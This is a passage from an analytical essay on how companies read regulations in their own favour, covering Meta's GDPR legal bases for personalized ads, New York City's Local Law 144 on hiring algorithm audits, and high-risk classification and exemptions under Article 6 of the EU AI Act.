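Meta's reading was therefore at least arguable, since the regulator responsible for the company had studied it for three years and was prepared to accept it. The draft proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million, but this was for failing to explain the data processing clearly.

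### The Board's reversal

Authorities from nine countries, including Germany, France and Italy, objected to this part of the draft. On December 5, 2022, the Board ruled against Meta. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Binding Decision 3/2022 on Meta Ireland’s Facebook behavioural advertising processing*, the Board found that personalized ads were not essential to Facebook's services and instructed the Irish regulator to add a violation of Article 6 to its decision. In the Board's view, people use Facebook mainly to communicate with others.

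The Board had given other reasons in its guidelines. A user could hardly claim that Facebook had broken the contract by failing to show behavioral ads. People also have an absolute right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, which makes little sense if the contract cannot be performed without that use. And a company cannot rely on the contract ground just because its wider business model needs the data.

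The Irish regulator had acknowledged the point about business models, but considered Meta's case different because the ads were in the contract itself. Under that reasoning, any company could make almost any processing "necessary" by featuring it prominently in its terms. The Board's reading avoids this problem, but it requires regulators to decide what a service is really for.

The Irish regulator adopted its final decisions on December 31, 2022, and announced them on January 4, 2023. It fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, and gave the company three months to comply. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches* (2023) reports that the regulator had to follow the European Data Protection Board on the legal basis, but planned to sue the Board for telling it to open a new investigation. The EU's General Court dismissed that challenge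 in January 2025.

### Legitimate interest and the Court of Justice

In April 2023, as the three-month deadline expired, Meta switched to legitimate interest. This ground requires a company to weigh its interests against those of its users, and Meta made that assessment itself. Users could now object to the processing, but those who did not kept receiving personalized ads.

The Court of Justice rejected this reading three months later, in a case that had started before the switch. In 2019 the German competition authority had prohibited Meta from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. Meta challenged the order, and a German court referred questions to the Court of Justice. The Court addressed contract, legitimate interest and consent together in its judgment of July 4, 2023 (case C-252/21).

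For the contract ground, the Court required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract. It was not enough for the processing to be useful or to be mentioned in the terms. On legitimate interest, the Court reasoned that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalized ads without consent, so their interests outweigh the company's.

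The remaining legal basis was consent. The Court accepted that a dominant company can obtain valid consent, although its dominance makes it harder to show that users chose freely. The company must offer people who refuse an equivalent service without the data processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

Meta did not change its legal basis immediately. Norway's regulator temporarily banned its behavioral advertising in July 2023, and in October the European Data Protection Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. Meta began asking for consent in November.

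### Pay or consent

Meta based its next interpretation on the Court's phrase about a fee. Users in Europe could agree to personalized ads or pay for a subscription without ads, which initially cost €9.99 a month on the web. The interpretation was plausible because it relied on the words of the EU's highest court. But the Court had allowed a fee only "if necessary" and had not explained when a fee would be necessary.

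By then Meta also had to prepare for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest technology platforms. It requires them to obtain consent, as the GDPR defines it, before using personal data from third parties for advertising. Platforms must offer users who refuse a less personalized but equivalent alternative. In April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta's offer breached the DMA and fined the company €200 million. According to Verdict, neither of Meta's two options was an equivalent service that used less data.

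Meta had already replaced that version in November 2024 with one that let people who chose the free service select "less personalized" ads. The European consumer organization BEUC, which had coordinated complaints against Meta, analyzed the new screens in *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026). After choosing between paying and seeing ads, users saw a message that they were "all set", although the choice about their data came later. BEUC thinks most users probably never reached that choice. Ad breaks interrupted the browsing of those who chose less personalized ads.

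The European Commission warned Meta in June 2025 that it could face daily fines, and Meta made minor changes. In December, the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to give users an effective choice, starting in January 2026, between fully personalized ads and ads that used less of their data (European Commission, 2025). A Meta spokesperson told PYMNTS that personalized ads were vital for Europe's economy (*Meta Agrees to Give EU Users More Personalized Ad Choice*).

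### The position in 2026

Meta removed the "all set" message in January 2026, which BEUC counts as an improvement. But the less personalized option still comes after the choice about paying, and it still has ad breaks. BEUC also expects that many users will find personalized ads already selected, because Meta carries over their setting from the previous version. BEUC has campaigned against Meta's model since 2023, so its legal conclusions are one side's argument, but anyone can check its descriptions against Meta's screens.

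When BEUC published its analysis in March 2026, data protection authorities had still not decided the complaints its members filed in February 2024, and a joint action by consumer authorities was continuing. Germany's highest civil court had also asked the Court of Justice whether a company misleads consumers by advertising a service as free while it exploits their data. Italy's €805 million fine against Meta in November 2026, reported in Sky TG24's *Garante* (2026), concerns a separate dispute about photos on users' phones.

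The risk to Meta's European revenue seems to have fallen. In October 2025, the company warned investors that further changes required by the Commission could have a "significant negative impact on our European revenue" (Meta, 2025). Its July 2026 outlook did not mention the issue. This may mean that the January design costs Meta little, although companies name only some of their legal risks in these statements.

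### What the delay was worth

The January 2023 fines totaled €390 million, which RTTNews' *Meta Gets €390 Mln Fine For Data Breaches* (2023) converts to about $414 million. From May 25, 2018 to December 31, 2022, Meta relied on the contract ground for 1,681 days:

$414 million ÷ 1,681 days ≈ $246,000 per day.

Facebook's advertising revenue in 2018, the lowest full-year figure in this period, was about $55 billion worldwide, or $151 million a day. If a fifth of that came from the EU, the company earned about $30 million a day there, and the fines amounted to roughly 0.8 percent of that revenue. Under the cost model from the first section, the contract reading was profitable if it raised EU advertising revenue by more than about 0.8 percent over what Meta could have earned with valid consent.

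The DMA fine was small by the same measure. It was worth about $234 million according to Republic World's *Meta To Offer Choices on Personal Facebook, Instagram Ads in Europe*. Meta's worldwide advertising revenue in the first half of 2025 was $87,955 million:

$87,955 million ÷ 181 days ≈ $486 million per day.

The fine was equal to about 12 hours of this revenue.

These calculations do not show how much Meta gained. Most of the revenue did not depend on the disputed reading, since Meta could have shown less personalized ads and some users would have agreed to personalized ones. The one-fifth share for the EU is an assumption, and the 2023 fines also covered transparency failures, so the penalty for the wrong legal basis alone was smaller. Meta also paid for lawyers and redesigns, and it could not have known in 2018 that the fines would be so low, because the GDPR allows fines of up to 4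 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Still, Meta's warning to investors in 2025 suggests that it expected personalized ads to be worth far more than 1 percent of its European revenue.

### Why a rejection did not end the dispute

A company does not need approval to adopt a new legal basis under the GDPR, so Meta could act on each new interpretation immediately and keep showing personalized ads while the authorities examined it.

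| Meta's reading | In use | Rejected by | Time until rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | May 2018 to April 2023 | EDPB, December 2022 | 4 years 6 months |
| Legitimate interest | April to November 2023 | Court of Justice, July 2023 | 3 months |
| Consent or payment | November 2023 to November 2024 | European Commission, April 2025 | 1 year 5 months |
| Consent, with a less personalized option on a later screen | Since November 2024, with later revisions | No one by March 2026 | Not applicable |

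The Board rejected the contract ground without choosing a replacement, so Meta could move to legitimate interest and the authorities had to examine a new legal question. The same happened with consent. The Commission's decision of April 2025 applied to a version of the consent model that Meta had withdrawn five months earlier, and the Commission reserved judgment on the version then in use.

The Court of Justice shortened the process by ruling on several grounds in one judgment, and since then the argument has been about the design of the consent screens. In 2018 users had to accept personalized ads or leave, but by 2026 they could refuse full personalization without paying.

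All four readings favored Meta, but the case that it acted in good faith is stronger for some than for others. The Irish regulator supported the contract reading, although the Board's guidelines had warned against it since 2019. The first consent model drew on the Court's words about a fee. Meta's use of legitimate interest is harder to defend after the Court rejected it in July 2023. Meta continued to rely on it for about four months, though it may have needed some of that time to build a consent system. The "all set" message is stronger evidence against good faith, because no uncertainty about the law required Meta to tell users they had finished before they reached the choice about their data.

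## New York City's hiring algorithm law

Hiring software is harder to check than a cookie banner or Meta's published terms, because applicants rarely learn whether a program scored their résumé or how much the score counted. New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to make this software visible. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

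New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. They have three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool.
- The employer must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess.

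The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law doesn't limit how large a gap between groups an audit can show, so an employer can post an audit with a large gap and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Employers don't file their audits with the city, so there is no central list of the companies that consider themselves covered.

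### How the definition narrowed

The statute broadly defines a covered tool as any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On an ordinary reading, a score might substantially assist a recruiter whenever it influences the recruiter's choice.

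The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, had to turn this phrase into a workable test. It proposed rules in September 2022 and received comments from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups. DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) then presented a revised definition, which the agency had changed "to ensure it is focused". The test survived into DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of the following:

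1. relies solely on the tool's output;
2. gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
3. uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review concluded that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the most significant factor or the only one. Many tools that help recruiters would therefore fall outside it.

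The agency narrowed some of the definition, but its final rule also dropped a condition from the December 2022 draft, which had covered only techniques that developers refine through cross-validation or with training and testing data. The final rule therefore covers more kinds of software than the draft did, but whether it applies to a tool still depends on how much weight an employer gives the output, which outsiders usually cannot observe.

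Employers can't avoid the law just by having a person make the final hiring decision. In one of the rule's examples, an employer does this but still needs an audit because it uses a tool to screen résumés and schedule interviews. To avoid the law, the employer would have to claim that people also control the screening.

### One résumé tool, several answers

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a job and buys software that scores each résumé from 0 to 10. The software is the same in every row of this table.

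| How the employer describes its screening | Does the law cover the tool? |
|---|---|
| The 100 highest scores get interviews | Yes, the employer relies solely on the score |
| The score counts for 40%, the recruiter's rating for 30% and experience for 30% | Yes, the score has the most weight |
| The score and the recruiter's rating count for 50% each | No, the score does not outweigh the rating |
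| A recruiter rejects some applicants, but a high score reverses the rejection | Yes, the score overrules a person |
| Recruiters see the score and form an overall impression | It depends on what the employer believes mattered most |

In the third row, the software's score and the recruiter's rating have equal stated weights, but the score may have more influence on the result. Suppose the software's scores range from 1 to 10, while busy recruiters give nearly everyone a 7 or an 8. An applicant with a 9 from the software and a 7 from the recruiter averages 8, while another with a 3 and an 8 averages 5.5. The first applicant ranks far ahead even though the recruiter preferred the second, and the same would happen across most of the pool. The software would effectively decide who gets an interview. The city could argue that the score's real weight was greater than stated, but it would need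 the employer's records to prove it.

The last row is probably the easiest for an employer to defend, because few recruiters could say exactly how much a score influenced them. It is also where employers are most likely to be honestly unsure. As Wright and colleagues point out, two employers can use identical software and have different duties, so an audit may protect an applicant at one company but not at the other.

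### How to calculate an impact ratio

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The selection rate is the number of people selected from a group divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate for any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate.

In an example from DCWP, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7 percent, the highest rate of any group. It selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 percent. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or about 0.84.

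If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss differences near the top. Two groups might have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top tenth, which matters if only the top tenth get interviews.

American regulators have long used a ratio of 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio does not prove discrimination, but it can lead to an investigation by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) or serve as evidence in a lawsuit. Local Law 144 does not mention this threshold, but it requires employers to publish the numbers needed to apply it.

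Auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, but they may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In DCWP's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.789. They are only 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio. The exception makes statistical sense, because selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But it mostly removes groups that are already small in the workforce. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20 percent of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The employer must still publish the omitted group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader could calculate the ratio.

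### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices that the law requires. They checked the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues checked the results and asked the employers to correct any errors, which turned up two more audits. In all, they found 18 employers with posted audits and 13 with notices to candidates. Only 11 had both in a form that seemed to meet the law's requirements.

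Wright and colleagues coined the term null compliance for cases like these, where a missing audit or notice does not show whether the employer broke the law. An employer with no visible audit may have used no covered tool, or may have decided that its tool was outside the definition. It may also have never heard of the law, still been looking for an auditor, hidden the audit deep in its website, or decided not to post it. Missing notices are even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers may send them by mail or email and the students did not apply for jobs.

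A short calculation shows how little the count reveals. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City, and 14 of those had posted an audit. Assume that all 14 used a covered tool. The share of covered employers that failed to post an audit then depends entirely on how many others used one:

| Employers with a covered tool | Audits posted | Covered employers without a posted audit |
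|---|---|---|
| 14 (5% of the 267) | 14 | 0% |
| 53 (20%) | 14 | 74% |
| 134 (50%) | 14 | 90% |
| 267 (100%) | 14 | 95% |

The study is therefore compatible with any violation rate from 0 to 95 percent. The employers were also not typical of the city. Most were included because they had recently hired Cornell graduates, and hiring software may be more or less common in other kinds of work.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 used their discretion to say that the law did not apply to them. The replies do not show that they were wrong. Of the other three, two supplied audits, and the third had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

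In public statements, several employers told job seekers that they did not use covered tools or did not rely on them solely. Not relying solely on a tool is not enough to avoid the law, which also covers a tool that has more weight than any other factor. An employer that considered only whether it relied solely on the tool had misread the rule in its own favor. But at least one employer may have erred in the other direction by posting a full audit along with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. There are too few known mistakes to apply the first section's test of whether errors mostly lower the company's burden.

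### Audits that employers kept private

The published audits were favorable. The 18 employers had posted 13 distinct reports, because some used the same vendor's audit. These reports contained 386 impact ratios for sex and race, and only nine were below 0.8.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). Wright and colleagues report that these interviewees believed many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market fail to meet the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers also had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

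The nine low ratios may not contradict the first claim. Each report contained about 30 ratios, and the nine low ones could have come from as many as nine of the 13 reports. The second claim is more important, because a company that has commissioned an audit can hardly say it didn't know about the law. It might still have concluded that the law didn't cover its tool, or stopped using the tool after seeing the results. The interviews also include no count of such clients.

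Wright and colleagues identified one employer that might have withheld its results. It had posted an audit with low ratios in two demographic areas but removed it before the students began their search. The employer did not respond to the researchers, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The rule requires employers to keep a summary online for six months after they last use a tool for a hiring decision. If this employer used the tool in the city at any time after July 5, 2023, it should have kept the summary online until at least January 2024.

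An employer that posts poor audit results meets the city's posting requirement but gives the EEOC and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients that breaking the city's law is less risky. They put the maximum penalty for a year of daily violations at $547,500. Separate violations for missing notices could add to this, but Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. However, the only federal settlement over hiring software they cite was for $365,000, which is less than that maximum penalty. The incentive not to post therefore depends more on the low chance of being fined than on the size of the fines.

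### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to Hoodline (2026), the agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period. On its page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report an employer that used a tool without an audit or notice. But applicants who never received a notice would seldom know that a tool had been used.

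Reporting a violation was also difficult. Auditors posing as people with complaints called 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one operator who told the caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

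The auditors also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. The agency had identified one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, their data and methods, the independence of the bias auditors, and how companies posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. One company could account for several potential violations, so the count does not show how many companies may have broken the law.

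All 32 companies had already published audits, and the agency had found them through lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows that official reviewers missed problems in documents they could read. It does not cover employers that posted nothing, where null compliance arises.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Its commissioner had made a similar case to the City Council before the audit appeared, testifying that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and took an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

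According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review bias audits more carefully and ask the technology office for help. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. The changes would therefore mainly help the agency examine employers that had already posted an audit or drawn a complaint.

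Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's auditors later concluded that the law did allow proactive enforcement but the agency rarely used it. If the auditors are right, the agency itself interpreted its powers narrowly.

### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026, soon after the audit. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws.

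In February, DCWP (2026) showed that it could act on a large scale without waiting for individual complaints when it sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies in a campaign separate from the hiring algorithm law. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, described only "quiet enforcement activity" under the hiring algorithm law and named no penalty against any employer. They and other law firms, whose business benefits when clients expect stricter enforcement, warned companies not to assume that this meant they were safe.

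New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and a Council bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office with a complaint portal. Neither would by itself require an employer to explain why it considers a tool not covered by the hiring algorithm law.

### How much an innocent explanation can cover

Many employers may have posted nothing because they used no hiring tools that meet the city's definition. There is no reliable estimate of how many companies use such tools. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, but much of this software schedules interviews or transcribes them, and the rule expressly excludes transcription. The students also searched only about four months after enforcement began, when bias auditing was still a new business.

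Some employers may also have changed their hiring to stay outside the law. A company that stops using a tool in New York, or tells recruiters to give its score less weight, has complied even if it did so to avoid paying for an audit. In that case the law may have had some of its intended effect, since its supporters wanted employers to think harder about these tools. Changing only the description of the hiring process would not have that effect, but the company's website would look the same in both cases.

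The innocent explanation could therefore account for most of the missing audits in the Cornell study. It is less convincing for clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and kept the results private, or for employers that thought it was enough not to rely solely on the tool. These cases are better evidence of self-interested compliance than the low number of posted audits, though nobody knows how common they are.

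Wright and colleagues would reduce the uncertainty by covering any tool that uses applicants' data to score or rank them, however the employer claims to use it, and by collecting the audits in one public repository. The EU AI Act also classifies hiring tools by their purpose, with some exceptions. A purpose-based rule would burden some employers that barely look at the scores. But a missing audit would be much stronger evidence of a violation, because the city would only have to show that the employer used such a tool, not how much its recruiters relied on it.

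## Classifying an AI system as high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies hiring software by its purpose, so a tool for screening résumés is usually high-risk under Article 6, even if the employer gives its scores little weight. But the Act leaves the classification to the tool's developer, which it calls the provider, and Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt some systems that would otherwise be high-risk.

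These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and establishing national authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

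No company can have broken the high-risk rules yet. The evidence shows how much room for interpretation Article 6 leaves and how hard the article is to apply, but it shows very little about how companies will use that room.

### Two routes into the category

The first route is through product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

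A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Only the specific uses listed count. The employment entry includes analyzing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The credit entry covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud.

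On both routes, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider therefore writes much of the text that determines its system's classification, just as Meta wrote the contract it used to argue that ads were "necessary".

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Among the systems covered by Annex III, only some biometric ones need an outside assessor.

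The Digital Omnibus narrowed the product route. Lawmakers thought the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to apply and might cover too much. Under the new text, AI used only for convenience, user assistance, performance optimization or quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Lawmakers also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly, and asked the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

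### The four conditions for an exemption

A provider can use the exemption only for systems on the Annex III list. The Commission had to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026 but missed the deadline, as Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports. It released a draft on May 19. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the four conditions, of which a system needs to meet only one:

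- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data or detecting duplicate documents.
- (b) It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing a finished text. It must not produce a materially different result.
- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
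- (d) It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

The reasoning behind the list is that such systems usually don't materially influence the decision. According to the draft, a provider that meets a condition does not have to show separately that its system poses little risk, but it should read the conditions narrowly and in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. A provider could therefore satisfy the wording of a condition and still be wrong to claim the exemption.

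A system that profiles people can never be exempt. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, economic situation or reliability. This rule excludes much hiring and lending software from the exemption, because such software usually exists to evaluate people. It can also cover systems that do not evaluate applicants. One of the draft's examples is a system that checks whether hiring decisions depart from company policy. The system could meet condition (c), but the provider cannot exempt it because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

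Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the Annex III list. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the Commission's position is that there is no "human-in-the-loop exemption". The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or that it improves finished work. If the Commission keeps this position, it will close off one of the avoision strategies that Yew and colleagues described, at least for systems that meet the Act's definition of AI.

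### How the exemption entered the law

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. In December 2022 the member states proposed to leave out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 covered a listed system only if it posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify the national authority, which could object within three months. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on the four conditions for exemption and the rule on profiling. They dropped the notification but required providers to document their assessment and register the system.

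An exemption makes sense because without one, the same duties would apply to a program that sorts school applications by grade level and a program that recommends whom to admit.

Critics objected mainly that the exemption let companies decide whether the law applied to them, and in September 2023 more than 100 civil society organizations asked lawmakers to remove it for this reason. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues more broadly that lobbying by large technology companies and member states weakened the Act and left it with far-reaching exceptions, too much self-certification and weak oversight.

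Lawmakers could have met the main objection and still had an exemption by adopting the Parliament's version, under which an authority would have received every claim and had a fixed time to answer it. This would have created more work for authorities that in many countries did not yet exist.

### Narrow tasks, split systems and disclaimers

The Commission's draft addresses several favorable readings that providers might try, such as describing a task as narrower than it is. In the draft's example, software for visa applications could be exempt if it scans documents, converts them to text and files them in fixed folders. It would lose the exemption if it ranked or hid documents, labeled them "useful" or "less useful", or suggested next steps. Under a similar test for preparatory tasks, a system could be exempt if it gives an official general background, such as the relevant law, but not if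 it makes a recommendation on the particular case.

A provider might also split a product into parts that look harmless on their own. One module could extract data from résumés, another could compare the data with the job description, and a third could arrange the results on a screen. The draft treats the modules as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work through linked actions. Freshfields, a law firm, notes a limited exception for components that are genuinely separable and only procedural or preparatory. This leaves room for argument about what "separable" means, particularly when different companies supply the modules and each knows little about the others.

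Providers of general-purpose products such as chatbots could also argue that the user decides what the system is for, so a user who applies it to a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out this argument, but under the European Commission's draft, the original provider cannot rely on it fully. If the provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes it. For example, a company could not forbid hiring decisions in its terms and then advertise its chatbot by showing a recruiter using it to compare applicants.

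A disclaimer can still be useful to a provider. When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, Article 25 of the Act makes the customer the new provider and requires the original provider to supply information and technical access. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

The Commission's draft guidelines would settle many easy cases, but the Commission describes them as nonbinding. The consultation closed on June 23, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission had apparently not published a final version by early December 2026.

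### One hiring tool, two careful readers

Suppose a company sells software that uses a language model to read résumés and fill in a table. Each row is an applicant, and the columns show degrees, past employers, years of experience and skills. Recruiters sort and filter the table themselves. Two careful lawyers could go through Article 6 as follows:

1. They ask whether the product is an AI system. Both say yes, because a language model infers its output and does not just follow rules written by people.
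2. They check Annex I. No product safety law covers recruitment software, so this route does not apply.
3. They check Annex III. The tool helps employers analyze and filter job applications, so both conclude that it is on the list. A human makes the final choice, but Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that this does not keep a hiring tool out of the category.
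4. They look for a condition that fits. The first lawyer chooses the narrow procedural task, since turning free text into structured data is one of the Act's own examples. The second objects to the skills column. If the model lists "leadership" for an applicant who managed a shop but not for one who coached a football team, a recruiter who filters by that word will never see the coach.
5. They ask whether the tool profiles people. The first lawyer thinks it only reorganizes what applicants wrote about themselves. The second thinks that inferring a skill is a judgment about someone's ability to do a job, which the draft gives as an example of profiling.
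6. They ask whether the tool is part of something larger. If the company also sells a ranking module that uses the table, both agree that the combined product is high-risk.
7. If the company sells only the table and follows the first lawyer, it must document its assessment and register the tool before selling it. If it follows the second, it must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems.

The second lawyer's reading fits the draft better, but the first is not frivolous. The answer depends on one column of the table, and small changes to the product could make the case easier in either direction:

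| What the software does | Likely result under the draft | Where readers could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Converts résumés to searchable text and marks exact duplicates | Exempt | Very little |
| Copies degrees, employers and dates into a table | Probably exempt | Whether frequent copying errors would influence decisions |
| Infers skills from descriptions of past work | Unclear, probably high-risk | Whether an inferred skill evaluates the applicant |
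| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | Very little |

A company could respond by removing the skills column, which would change the product and probably serve the law's purpose. Renaming the column "keywords" would change only the product's description.

Companies have less room to argue that credit-scoring software qualifies for the exemption, because predicting whether someone will repay a loan evaluates their economic situation and is therefore profiling. They may instead dispute whom the software evaluates, since Annex III covers credit checks on natural persons but not on companies. The European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but in one of its examples, scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not count as evaluating a natural person if the system uses only business data. A lender scoring a self-employed plumber who pays for both tools and groceries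 from one bank account would have to decide which data belong to the business.

### How often the answer is unclear

The best-known attempt to measure uncertainty about which systems are high-risk is *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI. It assessed 106 AI systems used in business and classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as not high-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40 percent. The unclear cases were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

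The share of high-risk systems could therefore be anywhere from 18 percent, if every unclear system fell outside the category, to 58 percent, if every one fell inside. In 2021 the Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent. If companies always chose the lighter reading, more than two-thirds of the systems that might be high-risk would escape the category:

40 ÷ 58 ≈ 69 percent.

This is an upper limit on the effect of favorable readings in the sample, since many of the unclear systems may have been outside the category. The study also used a draft of the law from before negotiators agreed on the four conditions. The final text and the Commission's examples may have resolved some of the unclear cases, while the exemption has created new ones. appliedAI works with companies that would have to comply, so it had some interest in showing that the rules were unclear, although it could find ambiguity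 in a draft law without exaggerating.

In a study by Schnitzer and colleagues, 78 employees tried a classification tool. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about the product route, which asked whether one of about 20 EU product laws covered their system and required an outside assessment. Few engineers could answer this without studying the relevant law. People also had trouble with the term "safety component", partly because EU machinery law defined it differently.

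Expert help was not always available or used. Only six of the 67 clicked on the tool's expert contact, although participants rated having one as very helpful. In the observed first round, only five of the ten participants who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool alone. Some people who were unsure about a question may have answered it anyway.

Schnitzer and colleagues observed several misclassifications but did not publish an error rate or report how many mistakes put systems in too low or too high a risk category. Their study therefore does not show whether participants tended to choose the lighter category. The one type of mistake they describe in enough detail to judge probably made systems look riskier. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system instead of its intended use. These mistakes may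 reflect honest confusion, but there are too few to show that it was typical.

A better test would have providers and independent lawyers classify the same systems, and count how often each group chose the lighter category. The public register of exempted systems could eventually supply cases for such a test, though lawmakers have reduced what it will contain.

### What outsiders will see of an exemption

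A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and give it to a national authority on request. It must also register itself and the system in a public EU database. Under New York's hiring law, by contrast, an employer that decides its tool is not covered leaves no record of that decision.

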